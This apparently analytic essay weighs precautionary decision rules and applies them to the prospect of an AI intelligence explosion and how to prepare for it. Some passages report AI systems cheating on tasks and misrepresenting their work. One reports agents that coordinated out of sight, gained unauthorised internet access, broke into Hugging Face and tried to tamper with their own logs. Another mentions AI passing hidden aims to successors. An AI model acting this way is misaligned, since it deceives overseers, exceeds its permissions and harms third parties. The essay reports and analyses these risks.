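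Gardiner has a good answer to Harsanyi, but his version applies to few hard cases. Steel notes that the conditions make the decision so easy that rules which usually conflict with maximin would lead to the same choice. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, similarly says that people should obviously take a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, but that real policies usually involve hard trade-offs. Gardiner thinks the argument over climate change is about whether his conditions hold. That seems right, and it means that the decision depends mostly on estimates of the costs.

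Others question whether Gardiner's conditions are the right ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that they match our intuitions about the standard environmental cases and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than ambiguity-aversion (a dislike of not knowing the probabilities). If people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes whose probabilities they know, they can take precautions without meeting Gardiner's first condition, that the probabilities be unknown.

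### Precautions with risks of their own

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) is that it forbids everything. It requires people to stop any activity that might cause serious harm. But regulating the activity might also cause serious harm, so the principle rules out both regulating it and leaving it alone. A drug agency that approves a new medicine may expose patients to unknown side effects, while one that delays it may let patients die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

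Some defenders would limit the principle to dangers backed by a minimum amount of evidence. Steel replies that this does not remove the contradiction, because there may be just as much evidence that the precaution does harm. His example is a hospital that gives patients antibiotics before surgery to prevent infections, although heavy antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that the precaution in that setting concerns only infection, so resistance doesn't count against it. Steel reasonably rejects this because the hospital has no good excuse for ignoring a harm it knows about.

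Sunstein offers a narrower rule, which he calls the anti-catastrophe principle. When regulators can't assign probabilities to a catastrophic worst case, they should take special measures against it. They should also consider what the measures cost and whether they could cause a catastrophe themselves. This avoids the paralysis in most everyday cases, since few regulations could cause a catastrophe. It helps less when either acting or not acting could cause one.

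Steel instead keeps the general principle and requires the response to be proportionate to the threat. He divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

Suppose officials want to ban a pesticide under the rule "if an option could kill people, don't choose it". The ban could cause crop failures and kill people, so the rule forbids the ban too, and the ban fails the consistency test. The officials could instead try the rule "if there is scientific evidence that an option kills people, use a feasible alternative". If there is such evidence against the pesticide but not against its replacement, the ban passes the test. If a limit on spraying near houses would protect people just as well for less money,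 the officials should choose that instead.

The test is stricter than it looks. Steel suggests that nobody can use the principle to justify a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, if no version of it can consistently recommend one. But the test requires officials to look for the harm their own policy could do, and they may not do so thoroughly.

### Infant seats and nuclear reactors

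In the United States, children under two may fly on a parent's lap, where they have little protection in a crash. In 2005 the FAA decided not to require a separate safety seat for them. It argued that some families would drive to avoid paying for another ticket, and driving is more dangerous.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in 2003 that safety seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. They calculated that extra road deaths would cancel this out once somewhere between 5% and 10% of the families switched to driving. If road deaths rise in proportion to the number who switch, the rule would save a net 0.3 or so lives a year if 2% switched, and cause a net 0.4 to 1.2 deaths a year if 20% did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which wanted the rule, doubted that many families would drive instead.

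The Wingspread principle would tell an official both to require child seats on planes, because babies on laps are in danger, and to reject the requirement, because families who drive instead could die on the road. Maximin doesn't settle the question either, since the worst outcome under both policies is a child's death. The rules from Gardiner and Sunstein don't apply, because the probabilities are fairly well known and neither policy would be a catastrophe. Under Steel's consistency test, the requirement fails if there is good evidence that it would kill more children than it saves, so the result depends on how many families would drive. Calculating expected deaths requires the same number and is simpler.

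Cost also counts against the rule. Newman and colleagues found that every dollar the rule added to a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. With a $200 ticket, preventing one death would cost nearly $1.3 billion, which would surely fail Britain's "reasonably practicable" test. Airlines could protect some infants for much less by giving them any empty seats.

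After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors, and by the end of 2017 it had shut ten of the 17. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The Carnegie Endowment's count of accidents implies about one major release of radiation per 7,500 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have about one every 750 years. For the closures to break even on deaths, an accident would have to kill about 825,000 people (1,100 a year × 750 years). The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Estimates that include the rest of Europe run to tens of thousands, still far below the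 break-even figure.

Someone who cared only about the worst case might still favour closing the reactors, since a nuclear accident could kill more people than the extra coal does in any one year. But over 36 years the extra coal would kill about 40,000 people, ten times the Forum's estimate for Chernobyl. The choice under maximin therefore depends on whether the worst case covers one year or 36, and maximin doesn't specify which.

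Germany's reactor closures also fail Steel's consistency test. A rule strict enough to shut a reactor because it might kill thousands of people would also forbid burning more coal, which was already killing thousands. Germany could have passed the test by shutting coal plants first, or by building more wind and solar power before it closed the reactors.

The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from a model of how pollution spreads and affects health, because nobody can identify the individual deaths that the extra coal caused. It does not apply to later years, when renewable power had replaced more of the coal. Counting deaths also leaves out the disruption of a nuclear accident, such as the mass evacuation around Fukushima. These are good reasons to doubt the exact number, but even a large error would not close the gap between 825,000 and the estimates for Chernobyl.

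### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Expected value works well for infant seats because the worst outcomes are limited. If harm has no limit, the calculation can fail because the expected harm is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in 2009, in what he called the dismal theorem.

Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and economists often build this into their formulas. In one common version, a society's wellbeing is −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's level. The table shows how much three disasters add to the expected harm, given invented probabilities.

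| Consumption falls to | Wellbeing | Chance, if it shrinks slowly | Contribution | Chance, if it shrinks quickly | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 1 million | −0.001 |

If the chances shrink quickly as the disasters get worse, the contributions add up to about −0.11, no matter how many worse disasters the list includes. If they shrink slowly, every further disaster adds another −0.1 and the total has no limit. Statisticians call the slow case a fat tail. Weitzman argued that the probabilities of extreme warming have a fat tail, because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes, as well as the middle, from limited data.

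Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of losing civilisation. Weitzman did not recommend that. He put a limit on how bad the loss could be, but the amount society should give up then depended heavily on the limit he chose.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of a little more consumption has to grow without limit as people approach having nothing. The second assumption implies that people should pay almost any price to remove a minute chance of an asteroid wiping them out, and they plainly don't. He added that a climate catastrophe would require governments to fail to respond as the warming became obvious. These objections are strong against the infinite result,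 but weaker against Weitzman's more modest point that the result of a cost-benefit study can depend mostly on unlikely disasters it leaves out.

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and four colleagues argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for harm that stays local, but not for harm that could spread everywhere and ruin humanity or the natural world. They reasoned that repeatedly taking even a small risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain. They therefore thought the precautionary principle ruled out genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not small-scale nuclear power.

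It is useful to distinguish local harm, such as a burst tank, from systemic harm, such as a virus that can spread to other continents. But the argument Taleb's group makes depends almost entirely on which category an activity belongs to. Plant breeders have altered crops for thousands of years without ruining the planet, and critics ask why the newer methods belong in a different category from the older ones. Taleb's group answers that the older methods made smaller changes and spread more slowly, but that is a claim about biology, which the mathematics of ruin can't settle.

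Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic powers to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life has an expected value of 100 days, so by this calculation he should hand over the wallet. The same reasoning applies if the mugger threatens enormous harm instead of promising a reward.

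The obvious defence is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. Without one, anyone could control how other people spend their money by imagining a disaster. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men disregard that risk. People already do something like this when they leave meteor strikes out of a refinery's safety plans.

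A cut-off can allow many small risks to add up to a much larger one. Suppose officials ignore every yearly risk below 1 in a million. A company could then run 1,000 tanks, each with a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of a deadly explosion, and nobody would have to address the combined risk of 1 in 2,000. The officials could apply the cut-off to the total instead, but they would have to decide whether the total covers one company, one industry or the whole country. They would also treat a risk just above the cut-off completely differently from one just below it, although no one can measure such small probabilities that precisely.

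In the philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there is a scientific case for it, for example because it fits what is already known or because something similar has happened before. The mugger's threat fails this test, but the tsunami that hit Fukushima would have passed, because geologists had found sediment left by earlier tsunamis. This test is a better filter than a numerical cutoff, but it works less well for new technologies, because a danger that nobody has studied yet will have little scientific evidence behind it.

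### Unfavourable surprises

All these rules require a list of what could happen, and the list may be incomplete. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people can allow for this without knowing what is missing, because past surprises give them reason to expect more. Suppose regulators must choose between two options. They understand the consequences of the first well, but those of the second depend largely on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Grant and Quiggin defend the precautionary principle on these grounds.

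Their argument works only if most surprises are unpleasant. This is plausible for a complicated thing that already works, such as a human body or a lake, because there are more ways to damage it than to improve it. It is less plausible for basic research, which has also produced welcome surprises such as penicillin. Familiar options can surprise people too, as asbestos did after builders had used it for decades.

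Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turn the argument into a calculation. Standard decision theory treats every case as either possible or impossible, much as a plausibility cut-off does. Dominitz and Manski instead give each case a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and assign another degree to "none of the above". Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so someone can take one case more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

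They then weight the usual rules by these degrees. For minimax regret, the weighted regret of an option in a given case is

degree × (best outcome available − outcome of this option)

and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

A regulator has to choose between an old pesticide and a new one. She can describe two cases, each with a degree of 1. The new pesticide is better by 10 in one case and worse by 4 in the other. If she adds up the outcomes weighted by degree, the new pesticide is ahead by 6, so she should choose it. She should also choose it under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 4, compared with 10 for the old one.

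She then allows for a surprise in which the old pesticide turns out better by anything from 0 to 100. If she gives this a degree of 0.05, it counts for at most 5, and the new pesticide still wins on both rules. If she gives it 0.2, it counts for up to 20. The largest regret of the new pesticide is then 20, so minimax regret favours the old one. Adding up the outcomes does not settle the choice, because either pesticide could come out ahead depending on where the surprise falls between 0 and 20. If she kept the degree at 0.2 but were sure that the old pesticide would be better by at least 50, the surprise would count for at least 10, and the old one would win on both rules.

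Maximin fails when outcomes are weighted this way. An impossible case has a degree of 0, so its weighted outcome is also 0. If all the real outcomes are positive, that 0 becomes the worst outcome of every option, so all the options tie. Dominitz and Manski therefore continue with the other two rules.

Dominitz and Manski suggest that climate policy may be a case for the precautionary principle. If warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing model, cutting emissions fast may be the safe option, while cutting them gradually may leave room for unpleasant surprises. But the regulator has no records to help decide whether to give a surprise 0.05 or 0.2, and the answer for the pesticide depends on that choice. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to assign a degree to the unknown, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful.

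## Whether an uncertain intelligence explosion calls for worst-case planning

Like the pesticide regulator, anyone deciding how to prepare for an intelligence explosion has no records to consult. Researchers disagree about whether an explosion can happen at all, but some want governments to prepare anyway, much as Hansson's engineer keeps lifeboats on a ship that will probably never sink. Whether they are right depends on how an explosion would work, how likely it looks and what the preparations would cost.

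### From Good's machine to runaway growth

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines designing better machines need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Earlier machines will have found the easy improvements, so each new machine may be a better designer but have a harder job. In farming and chip-making, companies have already needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The research group Forethought also notes, in *Once AI research is automated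 will AI progress accelerate*, that other technologies have positive feedback loops. Faster chips help engineers design the next chips, yet progress in chip-making has not exploded.

Most current work focuses on software, because a new AI model can start doing research almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. Suppose AI systems already do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

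If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. In general,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

so progress speeds up only if r is above 1, which means that each doubling of the workforce yields more than one further doubling. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes a year.

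| r | 1st doubling | 4th | 7th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 35 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. Progress continues in every row, but only in the last does it get faster.

If r stayed at 1.5 forever, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in the first four years and ten months. Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", doubts that anyone in the field expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he expects some limit to prevent it, such as a ceiling on what a given kind of chip or algorithm can do. He focuses mostly on the generation time, the time an AI system needs to produce its successor. Large training runs can take three months or more. If no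 doubling could take less than three months, growth in the last row would stop accelerating at the seventh doubling, though efficiency would still rise 16-fold every year.

Ord also shows that people can't tell from a limited stretch of growth whether an explosion is under way, unless they make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. If r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 later, or the reverse.

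### What AI companies report

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the figures that AI companies publish on how much of their own research AI now does. The paper has 22 contributors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the second figure. A company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code isn't necessarily making progress five times as fast.

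OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to the summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 22-author paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. However, Chan and colleagues point out that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people still have to step in when the systems can't finish. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's report that the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog. That is strong evidence that researchers find the systems useful, but spending doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

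Outside tests have produced less impressive results. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, based one test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements had together sped up training 33-fold. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, starting from an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes AI agents' contributions so far as small.

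Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's own results on real research tasks. GPT-6, OpenAI's newest released model, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

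### How far AI is from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. For growth to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

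Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers recently estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make the engineers more than nine times as productive.

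But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% estimate would exceed it. Another estimate, 2.5 times a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's contributors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The value of each point has probably also been rising, since early language models did not help with research at all.

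Chan and colleagues sound more worried, partly because they ask what would happen after AI systems had taken over all AI research. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

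Several things could hold back an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and in fields such as biology AI may have to wait for slow laboratory results. Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence is mixed, and they agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

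Forecasts differ accordingly. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts concern different events, neither of which would guarantee an explosion. Some models of an explosion also rely largely on opinion. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complains that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

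### The argument for preparing anyway

The case for preparing despite this uncertainty has five premises.

1. Nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion.
2. An explosion could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
3. People might have little time to respond once it began.
4. Preparation would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe.
5. Preparation would cost less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

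The argument doesn't require believing that an explosion will probably happen. It also sets a stricter test for precautions than maximin does, because someone who accepts the first three premises can still reject a precaution that is useless or too expensive.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew a related distinction between two kinds of conservative assumption. To protect investors from disappointment, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected number of vehicles will cross. The engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross and that most of them will be heavy trucks, to protect drivers from a collapse.

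Rob Bensinger, in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, thinks many AI researchers confuse conservative predictions with conservative plans. A researcher may call it conservative to predict that AI will have modest effects. But a company that relies on that prediction and does nothing to prepare for larger effects is gambling. The distinction is sound, and engineers have long made it. TEPCO could have put its generators in watertight rooms without believing that a 15-metre tsunami was likely.

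One commenter objected to the bridge comparison, saying that some fears about AI are like worrying that the bridge will speed up the traffic a million times. This is a fair complaint about fears that have no limit. A bridge engineer can multiply the expected load by ten because she has traffic counts and knows roughly what a truck weighs. Someone planning for AI has no similar number, so she first has to argue that a scenario belongs among the worst credible cases. The published estimates of r are a better reason than imagination alone to include an intelligence explosion, but they do not show how severe it would be.

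Yudkowsky also assumed that planning for the harder case covers the easier one. An AI that people could trust with enormous power would probably be safe if it only controlled traffic, just as a bridge that carries tanks can carry minivans. This assumption is plausible for designing one AI system but less reliable for planning across a whole country, just as planning for the largest pipe break was not enough at Three Mile Island.

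### The break-even formula

The fifth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Preparation is worth its cost if

p × reduction in harm > cost

where p is the probability of an explosion and the reduction is how much less harm people should expect from one if they have prepared.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion would have a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people if nobody prepared, and an 18% chance if they did. Preparing would then save 160 million lives on average if an explosion happened. If audits and emergency plans cost $50 billion, and society is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the preparations are worth buying if they save more than 5,000 lives on average. They would do so if the probability of an explosion is above 5,000/160,000,000, or 1 in 32,000.

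Now suppose that people could get the same reduction only by delaying advanced AI for a year, and that AI would save lives through better medicine whether or not an intelligence explosion occurred.

| Preparation | Cost in lives | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and plans for $50 billion | 5,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| A year's delay, if AI would save 2 million lives a year | 2 million | 1 in 80 |
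| A year's delay, if AI would save 10 million lives a year | 10 million | 1 in 16 |

Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% should pay for the audits. She should also accept the delay if AI would save 2 million lives a year, but not if it would save 10 million. Her view of the danger is the same in all three rows. People can therefore agree on p and still disagree about a pause, a possibility missing from much of the public argument about whether to take an intelligence explosion "seriously".

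### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of AI's chance of wiping out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgement. There are no similar events and no such theory in this case, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Those who are good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction, and nobody can measure their accuracy at it.

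In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A precaution that cut the risk by a tenth would save an average of 24 million lives on the experts' figure and 3 million on the superforecasters'. If that precaution were a delay that caused 10 million deaths, it would be worthwhile only on the experts' figure. But if it were $50 billion of audits, it would be well worth the money on either figure.

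The objection is therefore strong against expensive measures but weak against cheap ones. Officials who refuse to put a number on the probability still have to decide whether to fund the audits, and if they decline, they are acting as if the probability were very low.

Other critics compare the argument to Pascal's mugging. Bensinger replies that extinction from AI would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely, because there are other dangers to work on. He is asking people to act on dangers that they themselves consider about 10% likely, and he cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of the machine-learning researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad.

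This answers the charge if the estimates are roughly right. But only 17% of the researchers contacted for the survey replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Another commenter argued that a cautious forecaster should give a probability far below 10%, since humanity has never gone extinct before and new technologies usually level off. Bensinger disagrees. Someone who shares the commenter's view can still support cheap precautions without falling for Pascal's mugging, because the precautions in the invented example break even at a probability of 1 in 32,000, far higher than the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal assigned to his mugger's promise.

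### Explosions that stay narrow

The second premise, that an explosion could be catastrophic, does not follow from fast progress alone. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI systems improve their own software, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It could improve quickly in those fields while barely getting better at running a business or a laboratory.

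*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. Ord also gives a reason to be careful with METR's measurements, which are based on the length of the tasks AI can complete. Even if that length went to infinity, it would only mean that an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

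Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, goes further and thinks that very capable AI has already arrived without changing the world much. His observation is good evidence that impressive AI does not immediately transform everything. It is much weaker evidence about runaway growth, because AI research has not yet reached the threshold for it, according to the best available estimate.

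Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could turn out badly. Threats could grow faster than defences. For example, AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time. A company or government with a small lead could gain so much power that nobody could hold it to account. And AI systems with aims of their own could pass those aims on to their successors while people were losing the skills to notice. The last danger is the hardest to reverse, because each generation of AI would help to build and check the next.

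None of these outcomes is certain, even if AI becomes broadly superhuman. Factories and clinical trials take time, and AI could help researchers make AI safer. The invented 20% chance of catastrophe could therefore be much too high or too low, and we can't use the formula to tell which.

### Warning time

Some people who fear an intelligence explosion think it would come with almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly in one place, into an utterly unprepared world. He expects it to work differently from today's systems, so steady progress in those systems would not show when it will arrive.

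People have already had some warning of the kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues describe. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and Cunningham and colleagues have listed the measurements that would show how close the threshold is. But AI companies use their new systems internally first and keep most of the important data to themselves, so a government might learn of an acceleration months after it began.

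The signs may also stay open to dispute. Bensinger recalls Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that there would be smoke under the door but never a fire alarm to let everyone know it was acceptable to act. Ord's result supports a version of this, since reasonable people could still disagree if they had good measurements near the threshold.

New laws and safeguards can take years. If the pace of AI research rose tenfold within 18 months, a government that began drafting a law at the first clear sign might not finish until most of the acceleration had happened. This is a good reason to write emergency plans and reporting rules beforehand. It is a weaker reason to slow AI down today, because a government could prepare a slowdown now and order it only if specific evidence appeared.

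### Preparing for the wrong future

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" they recommend resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals can strengthen their computer security, and companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. These measures help against people who misuse AI even if no intelligence explosion happens.

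They warn that some preparations for superintelligence would make society less resilient. A government that feared an intelligence explosion might allow only two or three trusted companies to build advanced AI. Outside researchers would then find fewer flaws, and one stolen or badly designed system could do damage everywhere. This directly challenges the fourth premise, because the preparation would itself be a common cause of failure. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a government with powers to slow AI research could use them against every company except its favourite.

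Resilience also has limits, because people can recover from a cyber attack only if someone can still repair the computers. If an AI system could outwit everyone defending against it, better passwords and faster software updates would at most delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming, so their recommendations are strongest if they are right.

Governments can use different forecasts for different purposes. GovAI's summary recommends that governments put auditors inside the leading companies, require the companies to report how much research AI does, and prepare emergency plans for attacks and job losses. Most of this would also be useful if change is slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They too have called for more transparency and better reporting of incidents.

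### Lives lost by waiting

In a 2026 working paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full.

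If the huge medical benefits come only with an explosion, the break-even formula changes in an important way. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, but has a 20% chance of killing everyone instead. If an explosion happens, a year's delay costs an average of 0.8 × 60 million, or 48 million lives. To save as many, it must cut the chance of killing 8 billion people by

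48 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.6 percentage points

The probability of an explosion cancels out, because it multiplies both the lives lost by waiting and the lives that waiting saves. A first year of delay would be well worth it if it made AI 2 percentage points safer. By the tenth year, researchers might have run out of useful things to try, and another year might add only 0.1 points, in which case waiting would kill more people than it saved.

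This is a better argument for a limited delay than for no delay, which fits Bostrom's own preference for a short pause. The calculation also assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay every cure by a year. If clinical trials, rather than a lack of new ideas, hold cures back, the delay would cause fewer deaths. Haste and caution would also benefit different people, since a dying 80-year-old may reasonably want to take a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would rather postpone.

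The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In 2003 Bostrom himself calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The acceptable delay therefore ranges from perhaps a few years to longer than humans have existed, depending on how much weight people give future generations, and no measurement of AI progress can narrow that range.

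Delay could also fail to reduce the risk. If careful companies stopped and careless ones continued, the chance of catastrophe might rise. In that case delay would increase the expected harm and would not be worth it, however likely an intelligence explosion was and however little was lost by waiting.

### Catastrophe without an explosion

AI could cause a catastrophe even if r never rises above 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. That would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion, including less time to test each new system.

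AI systems can also escape their limits at today's pace of progress. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated through an improvised message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The damage was far from catastrophic, but it happened when AI's feedback on its own development was still too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

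"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without such a break-in, over many years, as companies and governments replace workers, officials and soldiers with AI. Rulers who no longer depended on people's labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Each step might be profitable and legal, so there would be no single moment to raise the alarm.

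The possibility of catastrophe without an explosion changes what people would gain from ruling an explosion out. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with it and 2% without. The total chance is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 3.8%

If someone proved that an explosion was impossible, the total would fall only to 2%. These numbers are invented too, but the result holds whenever the more likely future has a substantial danger of its own.

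Better defences against engineered viruses would be worth having whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. A speed limit on AI progress, which GovAI also suggests, would prevent much less harm if progress never reached the limit, but it would also be much less of a burden, because nobody would have to slow down.

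## Which engineering methods carry over to AI development

AI companies could copy the safety methods that aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry use. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2021 that this would be enough. He said that people who fear extinction from AI had rejected other fields' practices wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" such smart people had ever made. A year later he urged researchers to write a specification hundreds of pages long that set out how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

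### The missing specification

Steven Byrnes answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people in all areas). Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could predict its performance from the properties of its parts and compared those predictions with detailed test measurements. If a device passed a vibration test but shook differently than predicted, they knew they had overlooked something.

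Byrnes then imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a modern cloud-computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. An AI system that could invent one would be valuable because it wouldn't need a specification.

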